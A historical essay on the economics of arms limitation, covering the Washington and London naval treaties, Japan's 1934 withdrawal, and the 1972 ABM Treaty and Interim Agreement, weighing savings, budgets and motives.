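The treaty let the United States and Britain each replace their capital ships up to a total of 525,000 tons, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. Apart from two British ships and a few that France and Italy could start from 1927, no party could begin building a capital ship before 12 November 1931. In 1930 the parties extended this building holiday to the end of 1936.

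Each party had to tell the others which old ships it was replacing, and the size, starting date and completion date of each new one. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, since a battleship under construction was hard to hide. It also put no limit on naval aircraft. Hughes had said in his proposal that a limit seemed impracticable because a navy could readily adapt some commercial aircraft.

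The treaty would run until 31 December 1936 and then continue unless a party gave two years' notice, and one party's notice would end it for all five. The Chilean–Argentine convention had required eighteen months' notice before either side added a ship, but this treaty had no procedure for adding ships while remaining a party. A party that felt threatened could ask for a conference to amend the treaty, and one that went to war could suspend most of its obligations under it.

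### What Britain saved

British ministers gave several figures for the saving, mostly in answer to questions in Parliament. In March 1922 Austen Chamberlain, the leader of the Commons, said that cancelling the four ships would save about £2 million at once and at least £30 million in the end, and that the conference would probably save more than £10 million in 1922–23 (Hansard, 1922). He put the cost of sending the delegation at no more than £50,000. Amery gave a higher figure for the 1922–23 saving. He said the Admiralty could offer a cut of only £4.6 million before the conference and another £15.2 million after it, less about £3 million to pension off surplus officers and men (The Spectator, 1922).

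These figures came from a department under pressure to save, and they probably credit the treaty with too much. The Geddes committee had asked the navy for £21 million in cuts, not counting any savings from the treaty. The Admiralty then offered £21 million, but about £11 million of that came from the treaty and cheaper oil supplies, according to Hansard (1922). Some of the treaty's saving therefore replaced cuts that the committee would otherwise have demanded from the rest of the navy. In May a minister put the reduction from stopping the four ships at £11,095,300 and the rest at £8,259,600, but he warned against separating the two too sharply, saying that the cabinet had both the conference and the committee in mind (Hansard, 1922).

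Over a longer period, the saving depends on what Britain would have built without a treaty. In 1926 the navy minister, William Bridgeman, estimated that the four cancelled ships would have cost £30 million, of which Britain had spent only about £2 million (Hansard, 1926). But the treaty also led Britain to build two other ships, HMS *Nelson* and HMS *Rodney*, at about £7.5 million each, which reduces the avoided construction cost from about £28 million to about £13 million.

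The treaty also saved on upkeep. Bridgeman thought that each of the four ships would have cost about £500,000 a year in full commission, so having two new ships instead of four saved about £1 million a year. Britain also scrapped twenty old capital ships under the treaty, which must have saved less than £2 million a year. None had been in full commission when the conference met. Those in reserve cost about £100,000 a year each, and the others considerably less.

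Amery, by then head of the Admiralty, gave a much larger figure in 1923. He said that replacing the old battle fleet to keep up with the American and Japanese programmes would very soon have added another £15 million or £20 million to the net estimates (Hansard, 1923). At that level, the saving over the ten-year holiday would have been £150 million to £200 million. This assumes that Britain would have kept up with both programmes for the full ten years, despite the slump and the Ten Year Rule. The £13 million is a minimum, based on the four ships in the estimates. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, since Britain is unlikely to have stopped at four ships while the United States had eighteen.

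### What the United States and Japan saved

Hughes said that the United States had already spent more than $330 million on the fifteen ships it offered to scrap. That money was lost, so the saving was the cost of finishing them. Some were 60 to 80 per cent complete and others had barely begun. If they were half built on average, measured by cost, finishing them would have taken roughly another $330 million, though this is a guess. The saving was reduced because the United States completed two of the battleships. The treaty also let each party convert two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers "in order to effect economy". The United States converted two of its battlecruisers, and Japan also converted two hulls.

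Japan probably saved the most relative to its income. In 1925 Bridgeman told the Commons that Japan's navy took about 15 per cent of its state spending and Britain's about 7 per cent (Hansard, 1925). Japan's total state spending was about 1.6 billion yen, so its navy cost about 240 million, half as much as in 1921. Takahashi had told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that because of the conference the country could cut military spending and keep "a little surplus for the future". The treaty was not the only reason for the fall. After an earthquake wrecked Tokyo and Yokohama in 1923, the government found it very hard to sell bonds, so it might have had to cut the navy anyway.

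Bridgeman's comparison also makes Britain's burden look lighter than it was. A member objected that the 7 per cent was misleading because Britain paid so much interest on its debt. Interest cost £1 million a day, nearly half of the spending implied by Bridgeman's percentage. Excluding it would raise the navy's share to about 13 per cent. Japan had debts too, so excluding its interest would also raise its figure, but the gap between the two countries would be much narrower than 15 to 7.

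### Naval budgets after the treaty

British navy estimates fell from £82.5 million in 1921–22 to £64.9 million in 1922–23 (The Spectator, 1922) and to about £55.7 million in 1924 (Hansard). But the 1920 estimates of about £84 million had included £23 million for winding up the war. Without that item, Britain had been spending about £61 million a year during its unannounced pause in building, not much more than in 1924. So the treaty mainly kept British naval spending from rising, rather than reducing it.

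American naval estimates fell from about $410 million in 1920 (converted back into dollars from British figures) to $322 million in 1924. This was a smaller percentage drop than Britain's, and prices also fell over the same period.

Some of the money moved to other ships. Hughes had also proposed ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the treaty limited only the size and guns of each cruiser, not the number of cruisers, and building shifted to cruisers. Dingman reports that Britain later laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined.

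In other ways the treaty saved more money than its terms required. Congress held back money for new ships in the 1920s partly because it expected another agreement to limit or scrap them, according to Costlow, and British admirals found it awkward to ask for more aircraft carriers while politicians were talking of further cuts. Costlow counts this restraint as a danger of arms control because it left both navies weaker when Japan became a threat, though for a finance ministry in 1925 it was a further saving.

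The parties kept to the cap on capital ships. In 1924 they had exactly the numbers the treaty allowed, with 22 for Britain, 18 for the United States and 10 for Japan, according to Hansard (1924). Britain began scrapping before the treaty was in force, which the First Lord called an "act of faith". Japan also acted before ratification, suspending work on its new ships and removing the guns from nine old ones, according to a summary by the American navy department in Utah Digital Newspapers. Critics in the Commons nonetheless complained in 1923 that no other power had done the same as Britain, according to Hansard (1923).

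### Had the three governments already decided to stop?

Costlow, an analyst who has worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon, argues that arms control typically ratifies decisions governments have already made. He thinks the treaty only confirmed cuts that the Ten Year Rule, Congress and Japan's finances had already made necessary. If he is right, the cap forced no further cuts, and the savings came from the finance ministries rather than the treaty.

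A good deal of evidence supports this. Katō had given up on his fleet before the conference met. Britain scrapped its old ships before it had to, which suggests it was glad to be rid of them. Churchill, who had twice offered Germany a pause in warship building before the First World War, was in charge of Britain's finances by 1927. That year he said that the real limit on each country's navy was its economic circumstances, and that treaty limits were welcome but not necessary.

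The three powers wanted to stop building but had not yet done so. In November 1921 Japan was still building seven large ships, and the United States had spent $330 million on fifteen. Britain had provided for four, which it would not have done if the Ten Year Rule had already stopped its building. The best evidence against Costlow is that Britain tried to stop without an agreement after the Armistice, then abandoned the attempt when its rivals kept building.

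The Japanese admirals also expected a race if the talks failed. Katō asked the navy in Tokyo whether he could accept a ratio of 60 per cent, when its policy called for at least 70. The navy replied that if Japan's insistence broke up the conference, "naval building competition, far keener than at present", would follow, and that Japan could not match American numbers. The admirals would have had no reason to fear a race if all three governments had already decided to stop building. Costlow cites this reply to show that American building capacity led Japan to negotiate, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim about ratification.

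His claim holds for part of the treaty. Most of the old ships would have been scrapped anyway, and the eight that Japan had not begun would probably never have been built. But each government wanted to stop work on the new ships under construction and would not do so alone, so an agreement could get them to stop without changing what they wanted.

### American shipyards, Pacific bases and the fear of war

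Maurer puts more weight on American strength. In his account, the United States "held the whip hand" because it had the richest economy, and Britain and Japan settled because they did not want a race they would lose. This explains why Britain gave up its claim to the largest fleet, why Japan accepted 60 per cent, and why both wanted a deal before the American ships entered service.

The Americans gave up more tonnage than anyone else and asked only for equality with Britain, although their president wanted the ships. They stopped building because of Congress. Krepon judges that neither the country nor Congress would have supported a vigorous build-up, so Harding's threat to race was partly a bluff. Britain and Japan could see what American yards were able to build, but they could not be sure what Congress would pay for. The threat might have worked less well if the conference had met two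 years later, after Congress had cut the programme by itself.

Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio mainly for security, not to save money. In return, the three powers promised not to add fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. This made it much harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan, so Japan was safer at home even with fewer ships. The Americans gave up little, because Hughes believed, correctly in Maurer's view, that Congress would not pay for such bases in peacetime. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic cables, which confirmed what Japan would need to accept the lower ratio. Without the agreement on bases, Katō might have gone home without a treaty, even though Japan was short of money.

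Of the other possible motives, the wish to avoid war is the hardest to separate from the wish to save money, because in 1921 both called for fewer battleships. Lloyd George feared both a war with the United States and the expense of an arms race. Borah wrote that after twenty years of naval rivalry any barren rock in the Pacific might start a war between Japan and America. Katō said that avoiding war with America by diplomacy was the essence of national defence. But Costlow notes that during the negotiations Japan changed its official description of the United States from a "hypothetical" adversary to an "inevitable" one. A government that expected war is unlikely to have signed mainly in the hope of peace. The evidence better fits a wish to save money and to hold the Americans to a fixed ratio while Japan was weaker.

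Dingman instead stresses domestic politics. In his view, statesmen sent negotiators to Washington to gain political advantage at home, most clearly in Harding's case. This explanation overlaps with saving money as a motive, since cutting taxes and naval spending was one of the main ways to gain that advantage in 1921.

### How far the cap was binding

How much the treaty constrained the United States depends on what Congress would have done without it. Three of the fifteen ships on Hughes's list were battleships well on the way to completion, and Congress would very likely have paid to finish them. The treaty allowed two, and the navy sank the third, the *Washington*, as a target in 1924. The other twelve were less advanced, and Congress, which had just asked for a conference on cutting naval spending, might have slowed or dropped some of them. The cap was binding, but on fewer ships than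 Hughes's list suggests.

Britain's four ships were each about 43,000 tons, well above the new limit of 35,000, so the treaty forced it to abandon its chosen designs and build two ships instead of four. After *Nelson* and *Rodney*, it could begin no more capital ships until the holiday ended. Given the state of its finances, this may not have mattered much at first, but it would have mattered more as the old ships wore out.

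The cap affected the seven ships Japan was already building but made little difference to the eight that existed only on paper. Japan's leaders disagreed about the treaty more sharply than those of any other country. Finance ministers and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw it as a way out of a programme that Japan could not afford, while many officers saw it as an insult. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji shouted in tears that war with America had begun. Katō Tomosaburō kept his officers to the agreement and became prime minister in 1922, but he died the following year.

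## The London treaty of 1930 and the end of naval limits in 1936

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to do so, mainly because Britain wanted seventy and would not promise the United States an equal fleet. In London in April 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on cruiser totals, and the five Washington powers extended their building holiday for battleships to the end of 1936. The Depression had begun a few months earlier, and falling tax revenue gave each government a stronger reason to save. But as the slump went on, some governments began to see building warships as a way to create jobs. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits on fleet size ended two years later.

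### Three governments short of money

President Herbert Hoover was looking for savings before the stock market crashed. In the summer of 1929 he learned that American defence would cost $741 million that year, compared with $547 million for Britain, and was expected to reach $803 million by 1933. He wanted to cut spending so that he could lower taxes, according to Time's *National Affairs*. That July he and Ramsay MacDonald, the new British prime minister, each postponed cruisers that they could already have begun. By the time MacDonald visited him in October, Britain had cut its demand from seventy cruisers to fifty, according to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994).

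In the years after the crash, Hoover limited the American navy more than the treaty did. The White House (1931) reported that the navy had saved $10 million in the past year and expected to save $10 million to $15 million in the next. Late in 1931 the navy asked for $401 million, and Hoover allowed it $343 million, according to Time's *Army & Navy*. He also chose to build only five of the eleven destroyers that Congress had funded, though the treaty would have let him build all eleven.

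MacDonald led a minority Labour government, and the Treasury was pressing the navy for smaller and cheaper ships. His cabinet broke up in August 1931 over cuts to unemployment benefit. The coalition he then led cut sailors' pay, and crews at Invergordon in Scotland refused to put to sea. But MacDonald feared that saving money on the navy would make other countries think Britain had "got flabby". He wrote to a colleague that a French delegate had told him Britain wanted a smaller navy only because it could not afford the old one.

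Japan's finances were under the most strain, partly because of its own government's policy. In January 1930 Hamaguchi Osachi, prime minister since July 1929, returned Japan to the gold standard, under which the government exchanged yen for gold at a fixed rate. The rate he chose overvalued the yen. To keep gold from draining abroad, Japan had to bring its prices down, so its finance minister, Inoue Junnosuke, cut public spending just as world trade collapsed. A new naval race would have wrecked this policy. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* calls the treaty indispensable to a cabinet that had promised fiscal restraint and better relations abroad.

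### What the 1930 treaty capped and what it saved

Britain and the United States agreed to cut their capital ships to fifteen each, and Japan to nine. All three also accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy refused such limits, because France would not let Italy have an equal navy and wanted a promise of British help against attack. An "escalator" clause therefore let any of the three exceed its tonnage limits if a country not bound by them built heavily.

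Within days, the British government published an estimate of its savings. It said that without the agreement Britain would probably have spent £50 million on battleships by 1936. Scrapping old ships at once would save another £4 million, and lower totals for smaller ships would save at least £15 million, according to *Many Millions Saved*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The £50 million figure is fairly reliable because the Washington treaty had set a timetable under which Britain could begin replacing battleships in 1931. Over six years, it averages about £8 million a year, roughly a sixth of the navy's budget. The £15 million figure is less reliable because the government calculated it by comparing the new totals with its own 1927 proposal at Geneva.

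The American claim has the same weakness on a larger scale. Hoover (1930), in *Statement About the London Naval Conference*, estimated that the ships allowed by the treaty would cost the United States $550 million to $650 million over six years, compared with $1.4 billion to $1.75 billion for a fleet equal to the one Britain had wanted at Geneva. He put the American saving at up to $1 billion, counting upkeep, and the world's at perhaps $2.5 billion. But he also said it was hopeless to expect public support for building on the Geneva scale, so by his own account the United States would not have spent most of the money he claimed to have saved.

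Henry Stimson, the secretary of state, gave the Senate a narrower figure for battleship replacements, which Papers Past reported as £80 million, or about $390 million. This is the better of the two estimates, though Congress had been slow to pay for ships throughout the 1920s and might not have replaced the battleships on time.

The treaty scarcely limited American cruisers. In April 1930 the British Empire had 327,000 tons of cruisers built and less than twenty years old, Japan had 160,750 and the United States had 90,500. The treaty allowed the United States about 323,000 tons, more than three times what it had. A member of Parliament asked whether every fleet but the British would have to grow to reach the agreed figures. The minister in charge of the navy called this "a most unfair light", but did not deny it. Britain's own ceiling was a real limit compared with the seventy cruisers the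 Admiralty wanted, but much less of one compared with what the Treasury would have paid for.

The treaty constrained Japan's building of heavy cruisers, those with eight-inch guns. Japan already had the twelve it was allowed and could not begin another before 1936. But it kept only part of the saving. To win the navy's consent, the cabinet had promised to make up for the ships the navy gave up, mostly with types the treaty did not limit and with aircraft. The navy asked for about 500 million yen. After months of argument it received about 374 million, roughly three-quarters of the money saved, which left some 134 million for tax cuts.

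### The dispute in Tokyo

In November 1929 Hamaguchi's cabinet had resolved to ask for 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers and in all smaller warships together. His delegates in London got nearly 70 per cent overall but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The Americans agreed to delay their last three heavy cruisers, so in practice Japan would stay at about 70 per cent in that class until 1936. Vice Admiral Yamanashi Katsunoshin, the deputy navy minister, accepted this because the real ratio was what Japan had wanted. Katō Kanji, who had wept over the Washington ratio in 1921 and was now chief of the naval staff, tried to persuade the emperor to block the treaty.

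Under the constitution the emperor commanded the armed forces. The naval staff claimed that the cabinet had infringed his authority by accepting a limit the staff had advised against. The cabinet replied that a treaty about foreign relations and money was its responsibility. Hamaguchi argued before the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, that refusing the treaty would probably mean another cruiser race and that Japan could present its case again at the next conference. The council gave way, and Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930.

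The finance ministry won the dispute, but Katō and several admirals on both sides resigned. In November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station, and he died the following year. Over the next few years the naval staff forced out most of the officers who had backed the treaty, as Fanning relates, so that by 1934 few in the navy would defend it. Because Hamaguchi had promised another hearing, the navy also expected a better ratio in 1935.

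### When spending came to look useful

MacDonald had suggested to Hoover in October 1929 that some battleship building should continue because of its effect on unemployment. The idea mattered little then, but it became harder to ignore as shipyards emptied. A government that is already supporting unemployed shipyard workers pays less, in effect, to have them build a ship. In the two-state model, this lowers *c*, the cost of building as the government weighs it, even though the price of the ship stays the same.

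Japan acted on this first. In September 1931 army officers seized the Chinese region of Manchuria without the cabinet's approval, and in December a new government took office. Its finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, had welcomed the savings of 1922. He now took Japan off gold, let the yen fall and began to borrow. He believed the economy was stagnant because people and firms were buying too little, and that the government should spend to make up the difference.

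From November 1932 the Bank of Japan bought new government bonds directly from the finance ministry. It then sold many of them to commercial banks, and these sales took some of the new money out of circulation and reduced the risk of inflation. Interest rates fell, so the debt was cheap to carry. *Policy Debates on Public Finance*, a study of the archives of the bank and the ministry, finds that the bank was confident it could keep control of the money supply, whereas historians used to say that Takahashi forced the arrangement on it.

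Japan's budget for 1932 rose by about a third, to 2.02 billion yen. Of the increase, 290 million yen went to the war in Manchuria and 160 million to public works, according to JACAR, a Japanese archive of official records. Borrowing paid for 34 per cent of the budget, up from 2 per cent the year before. The economy then recovered unusually fast, helped by both cheap exports and military orders, according to *Contemporary Economic History of Japan* (Takeda, 2004). The navy's spending rose from about 404 million yen in 1933 to 530 million in 1935, and its spending on shipbuilding more than doubled, from 78 million to 176 million.

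The table shows Japan's military spending as a share of its general budget and of its national income, based on Takeda, and approximate naval spending in the United States and Britain. American fiscal years end in June, and British fiscal years begin in April.

| Year | Japan: military share of budget | Japan: military share of national income | US navy | British navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 28.4% | 3.0% | $374m | £53m |
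| 1931 | 30.8% | 3.5% | $354m | £51m |
| 1932 | 35.2% | 5.2% | $358m | £50m |
| 1933 | 38.7% | 5.8% | $349m | £54m |
| 1934 | 43.6% | 5.6% | $297m | £57m |
| 1935 | 46.8% | 5.7% | $436m | £65m |
| 1936 | 47.2% | 5.6% | $529m | £81m |

Most of the rise in the share of national income that Japan spent on its armed forces came in 1932 and 1933. After that the economy grew as fast as military spending, and the share stayed level. Takahashi was trying to stop the growth of government spending, and he held the 1936 total to about 1 per cent above that of 1933, but he could not hold down military spending. Since the military share of the budget rose from 38.7 to 47.2 per cent over those years, military spending must have grown by about 23 per cent while all other spending fell by about 13 per cent.

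The American build-up began as public works. Carl Vinson, the Georgia congressman who chaired the House naval committee, had failed to get a building programme through the House while Hoover was president. He then argued that shipbuilding would create jobs, and Franklin Roosevelt, who became president in March 1933, gave the navy $238 million that year, about 7 per cent of the $3.3 billion that Congress had provided for public works. The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 authorised the navy to build up to the treaty limits by 1942, which meant 102 more ships. Spending was slower to rise and, as the table shows, was lowest in the year to June 1934.

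In September 1933 Britain asked the United States to put off four new cruisers, and American officials resented the request. Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state, told the British that the programme was meant to create work for some of the 12 million unemployed, according to III Publishing's summary of his memoirs. This explanation was true but incomplete, because the navy had wanted the ships for years.

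None of this broke the treaty. The Americans had stayed so far below their ceilings that they could build for years without reaching them. Hoover had defended the ceilings as a way to save money, but they now helped the navy get funding. Admiral William Pratt, the chief American naval adviser in London, had told the Senate in 1930 that the treaty would give the navy a building schedule to aim at. In 1935 his successor as head of the navy, William Standley, thought another treaty offered the best chance of getting Congress to pay for a full-sized fleet.

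Britain rearmed later and for different reasons. The cabinet dropped the Ten Year Rule in 1932 after Japan attacked Chinese forces in Shanghai, and from 1933 it also had to consider Hitler's Germany. Neville Chamberlain, who ran the Treasury, wanted to cut Britain's commitments overseas and concentrate on Europe, and in 1934 he gave the air force money that the navy had hoped for. The Treasury still believed in balanced budgets and, unlike Takahashi and Vinson, did not see building warships as a way to end the slump. Naval spending was only about £7 million higher in 1934 than in 1932, and the large increases came in 1935 and 1936.

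### Notice, withdrawal and a murder

Preliminary talks for the next naval conference opened in London in October 1934. Japan proposed to replace the ratios with a "common upper limit", a single maximum for all the leading navies, and to abolish or sharply reduce the ships best suited to attack. Its ambassador in Washington, Saito Hiroshi, said that Japan would scrap half its navy if the others agreed, according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*. Britain and the United States refused. Both had to keep fleets in more than one ocean, so equal totals would have left them weaker than Japan in the western Pacific.

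On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty. It had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, but none would. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said that Japan's basic policy was to end the ratio system and that it did not intend to enlarge its navy. That assurance is hard to believe, because in October the naval staff had asked its designers for a battleship with 18-inch guns, larger than the treaty allowed and than any afloat.

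Takahashi was finance minister when Japan gave notice, having returned to the post a month earlier after a short absence. He had not always opposed the military. In September 1933 he told the press that defence must come first in the next budget, even though this meant postponing his plans to repair the public finances, according to Papers Past's *Japanese Defence*. By 1935 the economy was close to full capacity, and he thought further borrowing would only push up prices. In June he announced that the 1936 budget would issue fewer bonds, which set him openly against the army and navy. According to Time's *Japan Red Ink Bonds*, he warned that investors had almost stopped buying government debt. He urged the services to take up a Soviet offer of a peace pact, which would let the two countries send home nearly 2 million troops from their shared border.

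The second London conference opened on 9 December 1935, with Japan still demanding the common upper limit. On 15 January 1936 Norman Davis, the head of the American delegation, said that the United States could not accept it as the basis for an agreement, and the Japanese delegates left. On 26 February about 1,400 soldiers led by junior army officers occupied the centre of Tokyo and murdered several leading politicians, including Takahashi, the finance minister, whom they killed in his bedroom. The revolt failed, but the next finance minister dropped Takahashi's policy of restraint. Military spending rose to 12.8 per cent of national income in 1937, although much of that paid for the war with China that began in July.

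### What ended the cap

The case that economic causes ended the limits starts with Japan's return to the gold standard. Hamaguchi and Inoue had tied naval limits to a policy of austerity, so when austerity failed, the limits lost their defenders. Silk exports collapsed and farm families, from which many of the army's younger officers came, fell into poverty. At the trial of the men who killed Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in May 1932, the defendants and much of the press blamed party government for both the misery of the countryside and the naval ratio. Takahashi's borrowing then removed the immediate reason not to build warships. Under Inoue the government could not have paid for a naval race, but after 1932 military orders appeared to be helping the economy recover.

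American shipbuilding to create jobs may also have pushed Japan out of the naval limits. The ratio had put Japan at little disadvantage while Congress left the American share unbuilt. In 1930, Japan had far more cruiser tonnage than the United States. Once American yards began to fill the quota, Japan faced having the smaller fleet it had agreed to on paper. Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act nine months before Japan gave notice.

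The other explanation for Japan's withdrawal emphasizes strategy and domestic politics. Katō Kanji and his allies had objected to an inferior ratio since 1921 and wanted equality for status as well as security. The conquest of Manchuria made a clash with the United States more likely, and Japan's departure from the League of Nations in 1933 removed another reason to please the Western powers. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, argue that the Depression turned Americans inward, and that Japan's admirals concluded the United States no longer had the will to build a large navy. They say Japanese militarists left because the limits now held Japan back in a naval race it could win, at least for a while.

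The order of events supports the political explanation. The fight over the ratio was in 1930, when Japan was cutting its budget and the United States was building fewer ships than its limits allowed. The army entered Manchuria in September 1931, three months before Takahashi took office and began to borrow. His reflation therefore cannot have started the navy's revolt or the expansion on the mainland, though it paid for both. The American programme of 1933 and 1934 probably made the Japanese navy more determined to leave, but the officers who wanted to leave had been gaining control since 1930.

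The last year of the talks is the strongest evidence against the view that the cap ended because Japan no longer minded the expense. If that were the reason, Takahashi's attempt to reduce borrowing in 1935 should have made the government more willing to renew, but Japan left the conference seven months after he announced the policy. His murder came after both Japan's notice and its withdrawal, so it cannot explain either, though it did remove the most effective remaining opponent of the arms programme that followed.

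In 1936 Japan, the poorest of the three naval powers, abandoned the limits, while the United States, the richest, wanted to keep them, although the richest party might be expected to leave first because it minds the expense least. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, had expressed "genuine regret" at Japan's notice that it would leave. Only Britain and the United States were ready to continue limits on total tonnage, according to Senate testimony on the treaty reproduced by ibiblio. Japan's finance ministry still wanted to cut spending, but it no longer decided whether Japan would accept a limit.

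Japan's proposal did not call for more spending, since a common limit at a low level would have saved everyone money. The parties disagreed over how much each navy should have, which the model leaves out, and the size of the total saving did not help them settle it. Hull pointed out that the United States and Britain were much wealthier than Japan, so Japan would have trouble keeping up if the talks failed. Japan's admirals knew this too, but they doubted that the Americans would spend as much as they could afford.

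The Depression was still an important factor. It discredited the politicians who had defended the limits, and the borrowing that followed let the navy prepare for a race it could not have paid for in 1930. Without the slump, Hamaguchi's party might have stayed in office and had its promised hearing on the ratio in 1935. It would then have needed the Americans to grant a better ratio or the navy to back down again, and it had barely managed to make the navy back down in 1930.

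Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. It limited the size and guns of each type of ship but not how many each navy could have, so it could not hold down total spending. Battleship guns would be limited to 14 inches if Japan agreed. The British government was still seeking Japan's assurance in 1937, according to the Office of the Historian at the State Department, but Japan refused. The old caps expired on 31 December 1936, and British yards laid down two battleships the next morning. The United States started a battleship in October 1937, and Japan began the first of its giant battleships in November. Britain's two ships must have been planned long in advance, which suggests that by 1936 the building holiday was holding back the British navy, although the government had once been glad of an excuse not to build.

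## The 1972 limits on missile defences and missile launchers

After the naval limits ended in 1936, the great powers did not cap the numbers of their main weapons again until 1972. On 26 May that year, in Moscow, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the weapons each side could use to shoot down the other's missiles. It had no end date and lasted thirty years. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Both resulted from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969, while the United States was fighting an expensive war in Vietnam.

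### The price of stopping a warhead

An interceptor is a missile that destroys an incoming warhead. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was installing interceptors around Moscow, and the American military chiefs wanted some of their own. Late in 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised against defending American cities from a Soviet attack (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*). He thought the Soviet Union would add missiles until it could do as much damage as before.

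The attacker has several advantages. It can aim all its missiles at a few cities, while the defender has to place short-range interceptors around every city it wants to protect before it knows which ones will be attacked. A longer-range interceptor, the Spartan, could cover the whole United States from about a dozen sites, but it worked above the atmosphere, where light decoys travel alongside the real warheads. High-altitude nuclear explosions could also blind the defender's radars. Interceptors also miss, so under a 1959 plan the army would have fired three at each incoming missile. Engineers were also learning to put several warheads, known as MIRVs, on one missile and aim each at a different target, which let the attacker add warheads without buying as many new missiles.

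McNamara estimated what the Soviet Union would have to spend on mobile missiles to offset each dollar of American defence. His estimate depended on how many Americans Moscow believed it had to be able to kill to deter an American attack.

| American deaths that Moscow thinks will deter | Soviet cost of offsetting $1 of American defence |
|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
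| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

In these estimates, the familiar claim that offence was cheaper than defence holds only if Moscow was content to threaten fewer than 44 million people. But McNamara also warned that, if past projects were any guide, the defences would cost 50 to 100 per cent more than estimated. If they cost twice as much, every Soviet figure in the table halves, and offsetting the defence becomes relatively cheaper at every level. Soviet missiles might also have overrun their budgets, so the bottom rows remain uncertain.

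The larger of the two defences McNamara examined had 8,500 interceptors, most of them around the fifty largest cities, and would have cost $19.4 billion before any overruns. It would have cut American deaths in a Soviet first strike from about 100 million to 10 million if the Soviet Union did nothing, but deaths would have climbed back to 75 million if it added 650 missiles. With a smaller $9.9 billion version, 200 extra Soviet missiles would have raised deaths from 15 million to 90 million. McNamara expected unprotected cities to demand protection too, raising the cost to about $40 billion over ten years. Both countries would then spend far more "without any gain in real security to either side". He recommended talks with Moscow to limit such defences.

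An interceptor was therefore a worse buy than a battleship, because a rival could match a battleship only by spending about as much. In the two-state model, the advantage from building alone, *a*, was small and short-lived. Neither side would have needed a treaty if governments bought weapons only when the advantage justified the price, but they also bought poor defences. The Soviet Union had spent more than the United States on defence against bombers for over a decade, although American officials estimated that about 85 per cent of American bombers would get through. In 1959 the American army asked for a missile defence costing $13 billion to $14 billion. President Eisenhower refused, and McNamara later judged that the army would have had to tear most of it out almost before it was ready.

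### Safeguard and the Senate

President Lyndon Johnson overruled McNamara in 1967 because he feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" in the next election, according to *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010). McNamara then announced a light system called Sentinel, which would guard cities against the few missiles that China might build. People living near the chosen sites objected to the nuclear-armed interceptors. In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a plan for up to twelve sites, of which the first two would protect missile silos in North Dakota and Montana.

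Brookings, the American research institute, puts Safeguard's total expected cost, including operations, at $10.3 billion, or $43.2 billion in 1996 prices. The United States was spending about $80 billion a year on defence, so Safeguard alone would not have strained the budget. But it came up for a vote when much of Congress wanted to cut any military programme it could. Hunt (2015), in *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military, 1969–1973*, describes members of Congress and domestic critics pressing for more money for housing, education, the environment and Medicare, the health programme for the elderly. The Pentagon also had to raise pay because Nixon wanted volunteers to replace conscripts. Spinardi adds that Vietnam and the defence of Europe had reduced the army's own interest in missile defence.

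On 6 August 1969 opponents came within one vote of stopping Safeguard in the Senate. They had first backed a proposal by the senators John Sherman Cooper and Philip Hart to pay for research but not deployment. Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, would not vote for any Safeguard money, so the opponents united behind her amendment, which barred spending on Safeguard but allowed research on other missile defences. The senators split 50 to 50. A tied amendment fails, so Vice-President Spiro Agnew's vote only made the result 51 to 50, according to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*, though many accounts say his vote saved the programme.

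Cost was one objection among several, so a senator could vote against Safeguard without believing that the country was short of money. Senator Edmund Muskie warned that early deployment would "embroil the American people in costs and consequences we will regret", according to the Congressional Record. Others thought that Safeguard would provoke the Soviet Union or that it would not work, and government officials privately shared the doubt that it would work. One army analysis found that the first two sites would save only twenty American missiles in an all-out Soviet attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little. Each site depended on one large radar, which an enemy could destroy first.

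As in 1921, Congress wanted to save money but the president wanted the weapons. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told him that a complete ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest. Nixon later said that he had wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip. Spinardi found no definitive evidence for this in the archives and thinks that at first Nixon also wanted the defence for its own sake.

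### What is known of Soviet motives

In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected McNamara's case for limiting missile defences. Three years later, when the Americans offered to let each country defend only its capital, Soviet negotiators accepted almost at once.

Economic difficulty may explain part of the change. Wolfe (1970), an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, told a Senate subcommittee in *Impact of Economic and Technological Issues on the Soviet Approach to SALT* that consumers, the armed forces and economic growth were competing for Soviet resources. He conjectured that economic pressure had helped to bring Moscow to the talks. Wolfe (1971) wrote in *Soviet Interests in SALT* that economic considerations had not been the main influence on Soviet strategic policy in the past.

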